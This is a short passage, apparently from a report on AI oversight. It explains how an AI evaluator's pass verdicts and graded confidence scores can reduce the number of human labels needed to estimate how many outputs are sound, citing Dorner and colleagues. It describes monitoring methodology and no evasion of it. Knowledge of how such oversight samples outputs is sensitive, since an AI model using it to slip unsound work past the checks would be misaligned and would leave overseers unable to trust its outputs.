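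These savings apply to estimates of the share of sound outputs among everything a system produces. They don't reduce the 82 checks, because the evaluator has passed every output in that group, and a verdict that never varies can't correlate with soundness. The evaluator's confidence does vary among passed outputs. Dorner and colleagues found that graded scores save more labels than yes-or-no verdicts, though less than half when the evaluator is weaker than the model it assesses. An overseer could therefore ask the evaluator for a probability with each pass and use it to decide which passed outputs to label.
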